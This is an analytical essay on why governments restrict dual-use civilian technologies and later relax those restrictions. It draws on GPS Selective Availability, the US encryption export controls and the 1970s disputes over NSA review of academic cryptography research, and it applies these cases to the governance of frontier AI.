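# When governments securitize a civilian technology and when they let it go

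## What it means to securitize a technology

To securitize a technology is to treat it as a security threat, so that people come to accept exceptional restrictions on it. Governments have securitized several technologies with large civilian uses, among them encryption, satellite navigation and satellite photography, and have later lifted many of the restrictions. Until 1 May 2000, for example, the United States added a deliberate error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS). President Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that this would stop at midnight. The official forecast, in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, was that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*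 reports that 95% of position fixes from the same receiver at a station in Kentucky fell within a radius of 45.0 metres on 1 May and 6.3 metres on 3 May.

The question of why governments impose and later drop such restrictions is relevant again because officials now face similar choices over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the well-documented cases are American, so they provide limited evidence about other states.

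### Threat, audience, restriction

The term "securitize" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at a peace research institute in that city. One of them, Ole Wæver, sketched the idea in 1989. He borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describing something, as "I do" does at a wedding. Wæver argued that a leader who calls a matter a security problem is claiming a right to use whatever means will stop it. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

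In securitization, as Baele and Thomson describe it in *Securitization Theory*, an actor (a minister, an agency, a pressure group) declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures, but the declaration fails if the audience rejects it. In the 1970s, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted legal restraints on academic research into encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The NSA hoped a committee would recommend these restraints, but the committee proposed voluntary review instead (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000).

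Scholars disagree about what must happen before a securitization counts as complete, and the 1998 book is inconsistent on this point. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found one passage that makes emergency action part of the definition, another that requires only that someone argue that a threat exists, and a third that lets the audience decide. Her own test gives the audience no role and has three parts: someone identifies a threat that justifies a response; that person, or someone acting on their instructions, then changes what they do; and they justify the change by pointing to that threat.

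For technologies, something close to Floyd's test works best, in which the evidence of securitization is a legal or technical restriction that officials justify on security grounds. A restriction is easier to observe than audience acceptance because it has a date, a text and people who must obey it. Audience acceptance is very hard to observe because officials write most of the rules inside the executive branch. For example, the Export Control Act of 1949 largely exempted its rule-making from public comment and from the courts, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

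Talk alone is a poor sign that a government has securitized a technology, because it takes so little effort. Hu, Zhang and Galligan (2025) write in *Technology as Statecraft* that the language of an AI "race" already securitizes the technology. Such language is reasonable to study, but if it counted as securitization, it would be hard to name an advanced technology that no government has securitized, and harder still to say when a government let one go.

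Floyd counts a measure as exceptional when a state applies its existing security apparatus to a matter that apparatus has not dealt with before, so the restriction does not have to be an emergency decree. Restrictions on technology usually take this form, with officials putting a commercial product under a law that Congress wrote for weapons.

The test does miss pressure that never becomes a rule. In the late 1970s an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society of engineers that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. If Stanford had been more timid, the talk would have been cancelled without any government order to show why.

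### Dual-use technology and the range of controls

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Diffie and Landau's example is the Boeing 707, which airlines flew in the 1960s and 1970s while air forces flew its derivatives as transports, tankers and intelligence aircraft. The US government knew that a foreign buyer might use the civilian version for military purposes, but it allowed exports as a business necessity. It judged each case by the aircraft's configuration and the customer.

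Civilian and military encryption were harder to tell apart. Officials first tried to sort encryption by strength, but a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. When officials cannot distinguish the two uses, a restriction aimed at armies and spies also affects banks.

A state that wants to restrict such a technology has plenty of ways to do it. Roughly from light to heavy, with their basis in US law, they are:

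| Control | How it works | US legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | An agency pays for research and attaches terms, for instance on secrecy | The agency's power to set the terms of grants and contracts |
| Prepublication review | Authors show an agency their manuscript before they publish | A contract clause, or the author's consent |
| Secrecy order | The government forbids an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 |
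| Classification | Only people with clearance may see the information | Executive order; for nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act |
| Export licence | A seller needs permission before a product or technical data goes abroad | Arms Export Control Act; Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Operating licence | A company may run its system only on terms the state sets | A statute for the industry, such as the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 for private imaging satellites |
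| Degraded service | The state runs the system and gives civilians a worse version | The president's authority over a government system |
| Exclusive purchase | The state buys all of the output in question, so that nobody else can | Ordinary power to make contracts |
| Compelled priority | A company must fill government orders before others | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Ownership | The state acquires a company or its assets | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment, or an agreed purchase |

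The order is only rough, because how many people a measure affects matters as well as how forceful it is. A funding condition binds only the researchers who take the money, while Selective Availability affected every civilian GPS receiver.

Classification varies most. It usually covers the government's own information, but data on the manufacture of atomic weapons are "born classified", which means they are secret from the moment anyone produces them, even a private person without government funding. Under this rule, a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The rule was hard to sustain once the information was available elsewhere, and the injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar material, according to the National Research Council.

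### The two export lists

The United States has two separate export licensing systems. The State Department keeps the munitions list, and the Commerce Department keeps the dual-use list, officially called the Commerce Control List.

The word "munitions" is misleading because the list has long included things that are neither explosive nor dangerous. Under an older version of the rule, reproduced by the privacy group EPIC in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, State asked mainly whether an item was "inherently military in character", and the buyer's intended use was not relevant. The current test for adding an item is whether it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage", according to *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

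Sellers faced stricter rules for items on the munitions list than for those on the Commerce Department's list, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). An exporter generally needed an individual licence for an item on the munitions list as it then stood. The State Department had no deadline for deciding, could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and did not have to defend the refusal before a judge. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed a specific reason to refuse, such as a high likelihood that the goods would end up in a forbidden country, and the exporter could appeal to a judge. Many items on its list could be exported under a general licence, without prior approval. Commerce also had to review its list periodically, while State did not, so an item could stay on the munitions list simply because nobody had reconsidered it.

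Diffie and Landau explain why individual licences were especially hard on commerce. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a major system. The licence also had to name the final customer, but manufacturers often sell through layers of resellers who do not know who that is or will not say. Licensing therefore came close to a ban on software sold in shops.

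The two systems also differ on foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer refused by one country can get an equivalent product elsewhere. Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing officials take it into account. By 1996 the law required Commerce to do so but left the choice to State. Diffie and Landau go further, saying that munitions law makes no provision for whether a refusal will work, so State bars an export it thinks imprudent even if the customer can buy the same thing from someone else. The two accounts are compatible because State was free to disregard foreign availability.

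The US Commerce Department's duty to weigh trade can lead it to loosen controls. Over the years, it removed licence requirements for much US technology trade with China because the products had become more widely available and companies pressed for access to the Chinese market (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

An exporter who thinks a product is on the wrong export control list can request a transfer through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. The State Department decides these requests. It has no duty to consider foreign competition itself, yet its decision determines whether any department will have that duty. On encryption, it took its advice from the NSA, the agency with the most to lose from a transfer.

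### Three kinds of release

The Copenhagen School calls the reverse of securitization desecuritization, the shift of an issue "out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary political bargaining. For a technology, the plainer word is release, which means lifting or greatly relaxing a security restriction. There are three kinds of release, and they are easy to confuse.

*Repeal* ends a restriction without replacing it. In the late 1970s the NSA imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and the government later withdrew the order.

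In *relaxation with conditions*, a government keeps the rule but gives more people permission under it. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* summarizes the American rules in force before September 1999. Under those rules, companies could export some products after a one-time technical review, while others still needed a licence that named each end user.

*Replacement* swaps the restriction for a substitute control, a different and usually narrower means of protecting the same security interest. When Clinton ended Selective Availability he added that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region, and the government's question-and-answer page, *Selective Availability*, describes regional denial as coming "in lieu of global degradation". (The political scientist Lene Hansen uses "replacement" for something else, the case where one issue leaves the security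 agenda as another enters it.)

A government that lifts a restriction may have replaced it with a better-aimed control and be just as worried about the technology as before. This matters little to a civilian with a GPS receiver, but it matters a good deal for explaining why governments let go. Some reforms hardly release a technology at all. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports from the State Department, which looks like a large relaxation on paper. But the staff who were to run the controls moved too, and Diffie and Landau report a sense that the form would change more than the substance. Changes in what sellers may legally do are a better guide to whether a technology has been released than changes in which department signs the licence.

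### Hard and soft nationalization

Nationalization is at the heavy end of the range of government controls. In *hard nationalization*, the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In *soft nationalization*, the company stays private, but the state gains decisive influence over what the company builds, releases or sells.

Much depends on the word "decisive". Banks, airlines and drug makers all answer to regulators, and hardly anyone would say that the state has nationalized them. A government contract or a licence requirement that affects a few foreign sales is not enough either. The clearest test is whose view prevails when the company wants to release its main product and officials want it held back, and whether the company has any real way to contest the outcome. An operating licence, compelled priority and a government veto over releases might each fall short of soft nationalization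 but together amount to it, so a country could arrive there without anyone having decided on it.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum of government control. It argues that what matters for an AI company is who has custody of the models, who may use them, who can authorize a release and who has the final say. Those seem to be the right questions about control, but ownership still settles other things, such as who collects the profits and whether the former owners must receive compensation. Ownership can also bring very little control. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but a minority shareholder may have less say over a company's products than an official who can refuse the company a licence.

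## Four explanations of why governments take control and give it up

There are four main explanations of why governments take control of a civilian technology and later give it up. The first is that the state always prevails in the uses that matter to its security. The second is that restrictions eventually fall because knowledge spreads and business suffers. The third, the substitution view, is that security agencies give up control once they have another way to protect the same interest. The fourth is that control is a political contest whose outcome depends on the relative strength of the state, firms and researchers. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what triggers control, when it ends and what remains afterwards.

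### The state prevails

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives the boldest version of this view. He claims that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of every dual-use technology that "materially alters the calculus of state power", regardless of who invented it or what they intended. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. Governments gained this authority in different ways. The US government developed nuclear weapons itself, while private companies built the telephone network and the government later regulated it and required access for national security.

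Grogan expects the same outcome each time because he thinks no state will let a supplier decide whether the state may use something its defence depends on. An electric utility can't cut off a defence contractor for making something the utility disapproves of, and he thinks governments will treat AI suppliers the same way.

He names three events that can set the timing: the technology crossing a capability threshold, a security incident, and a foreign rival catching up. In his view, release is only ever partial. The government leaves the civilian market alone but keeps assured access to the capability through a separate track of its own, much as it runs classified networks with no connection to the public internet.

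Others expect something similar for AI without claiming a universal law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes today's private development of AI as a departure from the state's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. It suggests that the US government may seek more control as it becomes aware of the security implications. *Soft Nationalization* forecasts that this control will grow gradually, without a state takeover modelled on the Manhattan Project.

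Grogan's claim is strong largely because it is limited to "national security applications". Governments run their own armies and intelligence services, so they nearly always have authority over how those services use a technology. That authority is weak evidence of whether a bank may buy strong encryption or a farmer may have accurate GPS.

The internet is difficult to classify. Grogan counts it as a case of state authority because of the classified networks. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, thinks it might be a best case for governance led by the private sector. The US government paid for the early research and was a key early customer, then deliberately handed the standards and infrastructure to private organizations. The body that writes the internet's technical standards later refused a US request to change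 protocols to make lawful government access to communications easier. Grogan and Vermeer can both be right about the facts because they mean different things by control.

Cryptography is a harder case for Grogan's claim. He concedes that the government "ultimately lost the Crypto Wars", the long dispute over public use of strong encryption, but replies that it had first established the principle that it must have access to the capability even when private parties hold it. But a principle the government cannot enforce gives it little control. If the state can lose in practice and still count as prevailing, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim. A testable version would be that after release the state keeps some working power over the technology's security uses that private parties cannot refuse.

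### Diffusion and commerce

The diffusion explanation combines two processes. First, other people work out the idea or foreign firms start selling the product, so the restriction no longer keeps the technology from adversaries. Second, domestic firms lose sales to competitors who don't have to obey the rule. Governments give up control when the losses have become obvious and the security benefit has mostly gone.

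Experts also take their knowledge with them when they move. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) looks at cryptography, satellites and Cold War export controls as precedents for AI. It argues that experts migrate to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful AI infrastructure. Over time this can make controls largely ineffective, even if nobody leaks a document.

Vermeer's account of encryption supports much of this. He concludes that export controls did not stop knowledge of algorithms and software from spreading, that motivated users got strong encryption anyway, and that there is some evidence US software companies lost market share to foreign ones. But he also judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide. A rule that doesn't stop determined adversaries can still limit the encryption of everyone who relies on default products. An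 agency that collects foreign communications may therefore have enough reason to defend the rule long after the first foreign product appears.

The diffusion explanation works best for things that people can copy. US officials hoped to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of 1949 ended that hope. But nuclear controls survived the spread of the knowledge because governments could monitor fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. According to Vermeer, dozens of countries could make or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. So the explanation should predict that governments will release a technology if its valuable part is an idea or a file, and keep control of it if that part is a scarce object.

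It explains less about why control begins. It suggests that governments will restrict a technology early, while few people have it and denying it to others can still work. Once they lift control, no effective restrictions should remain on whatever has spread, though officials may still control scarce equipment. The old rule would be as futile as before if a government tried to bring it back.

### Substitution

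According to the substitution explanation, a security agency has little reason to keep defending a broad restriction on civilians once it has a narrower tool that protects the same interest. That interest might be reading foreign messages or denying accurate navigation to an enemy. Restricting civilians is only one way to protect it, and doing so turns companies, scientists and members of Congress against the agency. The model case is Clinton's announcement on GPS, which paired the end of Selective Availability with the ability to deny signals region by region.

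If this explanation is right, governments impose controls when an agency stands to lose an ability and has no narrower way to keep it. They lift the controls soon after a substitute works, and they keep the substitute in place. If the substitute later fails, the old restriction should come back. Officials might therefore tolerate years of commercial complaints and then drop a rule all at once, with the agencies' approval.

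Encryption offers some support for the substitution explanation. Vermeer reports that the conflict continued after the export controls ended, with the government pursuing the same interest by other means, including attempts to insert back doors into cryptographic standards. But this counts as substitution only if the agency had a working alternative before it gave way. An agency that looks for an alternative after losing a political fight is adapting to defeat, which is consistent with every other explanation.

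Vermeer's examples do not settle whether governments find a substitute before they give up control. One example is key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare decryption key for authorized requests. Officials were promoting it by 1994, before the government lifted the export controls, so it came early enough to be a substitute, but the timing does not show whether it ever worked as one.

The substitution explanation is hard to disprove because an agency with a secret substitute has good reason to hide it, so someone who believes the explanation can always suppose that one existed. A fair test requires evidence that officials had the substitute before the release and that it influenced their decision.

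### Political contest

Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), gives the most detailed account of release as a political contest. It is about what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies. A general purpose technology, such as electricity, has unusually broad and deep effects. It is strategic if it could also "deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security".

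Each condition brings in a different actor. Developers must be able to capture the technology's economic value, because otherwise private firms would have no incentive to pursue it. The state gets involved because the technology is useful to armies or could cause serious harm through misuse, accidents or slower changes such as a loss of strategic stability. Researchers matter throughout because a technology this broad keeps opening up new problems.

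In Leung's model, each actor has fixed goals. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and lower risk; firms want profit; and researchers want to pursue research. But their control over four things changes: research funding, the capacity to innovate, the power to make law, and public concern. Only the state can legislate, for instance, so law is a resource for the state and a constraint on everyone else.

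The model has three stages:

1. **Emergence and promise.** Researchers make the basic discoveries, mostly with government money, because the work is too uncertain for private investors.
2. **Commercialization and proliferation.** Start-ups, patents and private capital arrive, and the market becomes global. The military value also becomes clearer, and people begin to worry about malicious use.
3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few large firms come to dominate. Conflict with the state sharpens, typically after a sudden event such as a prominent failure or misuse.

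As the technology matures, the state depends more on what firms make and tries harder to stop them from spreading the technology abroad. Researchers lose influence as firms become the main funders and leaders of innovation.

Leung scored seven candidate technologies on economic value, security relevance and generality, and chose the three with the highest overall scores: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She dropped nuclear technology because it has few general uses. All three histories cover the United States, because it led many of these industries for much of the twentieth century and most of them had had time to mature. She divided each history into stages (for aerospace, 1957 to 1991, 1992 to 2000, and 2001 onwards) and compared events with the seven relationships her model predicts.

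Four of the seven held in all three cases: the state relied more on commercial technology, it tried harder to stop firms from spreading that technology, its own support for research became less important, and firms' support for research grew. Government pressure on researchers increased in biotechnology and cryptography but not in aerospace, where most researchers already worked for the state or its contractors. A public backlash against firms that sold to the state appeared only in cryptography, and ethical clashes between researchers and firms appeared only in biotechnology. That makes 16 matches out of a possible 21.

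This is a respectable score, but the cases aren't an independent test of the model. Leung says she built it from existing literature and "general intuition", then refined it in light of the cases. She also explains the misses with three factors she identified afterwards: whether the technology began in defence or civilian life, whether the state is a critical customer, and how exposed particular firms are to public opinion.

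A bigger limitation for explaining release is that the model tracks how intense a conflict becomes but does not predict who will win. Cryptography counts as a success for the model because the state tried increasingly hard to restrain firms. Yet Leung herself writes that firms appear to have won on both export controls and compulsory access to decrypted data.

Her point about customers is more useful for predicting outcomes. Aerospace firms depend largely on government contracts, so the state could impose satellite export rules that hurt them. Encryption firms earned little from the government, so it had less power over them. The contest explanation therefore predicts that control lasts where the state is the main customer and ends where firms sell mostly to others and have the support of researchers and the public. An outside shock, such as the rise of a rival state or public alarm, triggers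 control. An "uneasy equilibrium" follows, which the next shock can upset.

### Leung's predictions for AI, seven years on

Leung classed AI as a technology of civilian origin and made three main predictions about it. The first was that the state would use tools such as export controls on AI firms and researchers, with limited effect on software. The government has used such tools. By October 2023 it was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Grogan recounts. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of technology governance professionals, discusses a later case in which a single government directive effectively cut off access to one of the most advanced AI systems. Leung's prediction was fairly safe, since the Commerce Department had already announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI. She also seems to have been wrong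 to rate microprocessors low on security relevance, since chips became a central object of control.

She also expected the rules for AI firms to keep tightening, but the record on that is mixed. A 2023 executive order required companies training large models to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but it has since been overturned.

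Leung also predicted that AI firms would split into those willing to work with the state on defence and those unwilling, and that the willing ones would mostly be less visible companies such as traditional contractors. A split did appear in early 2026, but it was between two of the most visible companies in the industry. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and the government excluded it from federal work. The next day OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. By Grogan's account, OpenAI's agreement contained much the same restrictions, and Anthropic's models were already available on classified cloud systems. The dispute was over who sets the terms, so "willing" and "unwilling" describe the two sides poorly.

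The remaining prediction, that AI researchers would lose influence, is harder to check because Leung gave no measure of influence. Her evidence was mixed. Protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, but similar protests at Amazon did not stop it from selling facial recognition to the government. She also named specific policies to watch for, including visa restrictions and prepublication review of AI research, which are easier to detect than a loss of influence.

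### Vermeer's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer asks a more practical question than Leung: which earlier system of governance might suit AI? He picked his four technologies because influential people already propose copying parts of their governance, and because they differ from one another. They are therefore better at illustrating possibilities than at testing a theory. He compares them on these features:

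| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical assets to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Leung, who covers all of biotechnology up to 2019, rates its security relevance as high.

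Encryption is the only one of the four cases without a physical asset to control, and it is the one Vermeer calls a cautionary tale. That fits the diffusion explanation, though a single case is weak evidence.

His other main finding is that controls work better when the researchers and companies they affect consent to them. Controls on encryption had some success while the NSA worked with academics to agree on what it could legitimately ask for, and they broke down as that agreement lapsed and companies felt shut out. In genetic engineering, researchers everywhere observed a voluntary pause in the 1970s, when the community was small and the questions were mostly technical. Decades later, leading scientists disagreed about whether to pause the editing of human embryos, which raised harder ethical questions and involved more people and more money. Consent is part of the political contest, and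 it complicates the claim that ideas can never be held back, because scientists can hold them back for a time if they agree with the reason.

Vermeer's advice for AI depends on how the technology develops. If it proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may work. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better model. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends partnerships like those in genetic engineering and warns that aggressive controls could bring national security into conflict with economic security, as they did with encryption.

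### Where the explanations part

The explanations disagree first about whether governments can hold ideas back. According to the diffusion explanation, they can't for long. Grogan's argument doesn't depend on holding ideas back, because he thinks the state wants to control strategic applications, not own the underlying mathematics. According to the political contest explanation, the answer depends on whether researchers cooperate and who pays them.

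The four explanations differ on whether foreign supply forces a government to give up control of a technology. When a foreign rival catches up, Grogan expects the government to tighten control, while the diffusion explanation predicts that it will relax control. Both could be right if the government loosens restrictions on sales abroad and tightens control over suppliers at home. Under the contest explanation, foreign competition matters only if the firms that lose sales have political influence. The substitution explanation predicts that agencies will resist pressure from foreign competition until they have an alternative.

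*Whether release waits for a substitute* can be checked mainly by comparing dates. The substitution explanation requires a working alternative before the release. Under the diffusion and contest explanations, the government can release the technology without a replacement and while the security agencies still object.

Finally, the explanations differ on *whether control can return*. Under the diffusion explanation, this is unlikely for anything that people can copy. The other explanations each allow it for a different reason: a new threat, a failed substitute, or a shift in political strength.

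| Explanation | When release should come | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state prevails | Only for civilian uses, with state access secured | The state loses all working power over a technology that still matters to its security |
| Diffusion and commerce | When foreign equivalents are on sale and domestic losses mount | Release before any foreign equivalent exists, or effective control long after equivalents are common |
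| Substitution | Soon after a narrower control works | Agencies lose a restriction with no working alternative in hand |
| Political contest | When firms and their allies outweigh the state | Release against weak opposition, or lasting control despite strong and united opposition |

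## Encryption research: can a government hold back a civilian science?

Before the 1970s, governments did almost all serious work on encryption in secret. They needed no law against civilian research because hardly any civilians were interested. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, recalled that the only buyers of encryption at that time, other than governments, were drug dealers (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Corrigan-Gibbs also draws on an internal NSA history declassified in 2009.

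When university researchers became interested, officials had no ready-made restriction to apply. Over the next five years, the researchers faced a threat of prosecution, secrecy orders, pressure on their grants, a proposed statute and finally a request to show the NSA their papers before publication. Officials wanted to hold back an idea, so the diffusion explanation should fit this case easily.

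### Public-key cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography". In older systems both parties needed the same secret key before they could talk privately, so someone had to deliver it safely. Diffie and Hellman showed how two people can agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap.

Suppose Anna and Ben agree in public on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. Anna picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends Ben the remainder after dividing 5⁶ by 23, which is 8. Ben picks 15 as his secret exponent and sends her the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Anna then raises 19 to the power 6, Ben raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper could find the exponents by trial and error when the prime is 23, but in 1976 nobody knew a practical way to find them for primes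 hundreds of digits long.

The paper also proposed systems in which each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found one that worked, now called RSA. Its security relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had discovered all of this earlier. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible, Clifford Cocks devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ made none of it public until 1997, but its secrecy did not stop people in California and Massachusetts from having the same ideas by 1977. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", according to its internal history.

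### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to host talks by his group. Meyer warned that the articles fell under arms export rules and that the IEEE and the authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

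Hellman had already tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether the group could keep publishing. Classification law came from an executive order and the Atomic Energy Act, and Schwartz found that neither seemed to cover unclassified research on encryption. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was a bigger worry because, read broadly, it could treat a public talk as an export. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech might well have defeated such a prosecution. Schwartz concluded that the group could legally publish. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

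This advice arrived three days before the symposium at Cornell on 10 October 1977. Schwartz recommended against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, since they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would hurt them more than a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

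The letter therefore failed, though it kept two graduate students from speaking. It also publicized the subject. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and the MIT group received 7,000 requests after offering its technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

### Two secrecy orders

A secrecy order has more legal force than a letter. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order, under which he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or information about how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned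 to sell.

Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October. It probably didn't retreat because of legal weakness, since the law heavily favoured the agencies. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), an agency head seeking a secrecy order needed only to believe that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office could not challenge that opinion, and no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Compensation was also rare. Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, ten of which had been denied, while the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders over 40 years.

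The committee traced this imbalance to wartime. Congress wrote the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 during the Korean War and never gave a rationale for secrecy in peacetime. Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation kept old secrecy orders in force without review until March 1979.

The law was severe, but it applied only to people who wanted a patent. According to the committee, a private inventor could publish without ownership protection or apply for a patent and risk having the government confiscate the idea. That choice was painful for three engineers with a product to sell, but much easier for an academic, whose career depends mostly on publishing. Officials had little else to use against purely private work, because President Carter's classification order of June 1978 barred them from classifying it unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest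 in it.

### Pressure on research grants

In 1975 someone with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, asked whether the NSA alone had the legal authority to fund cryptography. NSF lawyers found no basis for the idea. Two NSA representatives visited the NSF in May 1977, and an NSF official agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review. He also told them that the NSF would not accept an unexplained NSA recommendation against funding, and the NSF kept the right to decide for itself.

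The NSA had already missed its best chance to intervene when it reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". This is a basic problem with reviewing research in advance, because a reviewer can judge only what the applicant expects to find.

In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified. The NSF funded him that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to sixty days while officials decided whether to classify it.

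MIT objected when the NSF wanted similar terms for Rivest's grant. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it considered the new wording unnecessary and contrary to its policy. The two sides agreed on different language, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The NSA had delayed the money by about a year and won a reporting requirement, but it had not stopped the research or taken over its funding.

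### Inman's bill and the Public Cryptography Study Group

Soon after taking office, Inman went to California to ask the academics why they cared about encryption. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. He saw their point but worried that foreign governments would adopt systems the NSA couldn't read. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or seek voluntary compliance. It advised against doing nothing because the damage was already serious.

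He first tried legislation, with a draft bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act and its "born classified" rule. The NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over anything that touched on individual rights or academic freedom. Hellman thought that even a successful bill would have faced problems with the First Amendment and with scientists' habit of giving talks about their work long before they submit it to a journal.

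That left voluntary compliance. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all papers on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, and rejected it. One reason was that they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, since none of them had sought or received a security clearance for the work. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The one they proposed worked like this:

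1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which research areas to cover, and invited authors in those areas to submit manuscripts.
2. Authors sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explained them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could ask for review by a committee of five, two of them chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser.

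Authors and journals could refuse to take part, and they could ignore the result if they did.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the voluntary system. He argued in a minority report that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also expected the voluntary system to be a step towards a compulsory one, and thought the NSA would cite the group's report to support government controls.

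By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It judged that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. These figures are encouraging but a weak test, because the authors who took part were willing to let the NSA read their work, and none of them insisted on publishing a result that the NSA badly wanted to suppress.

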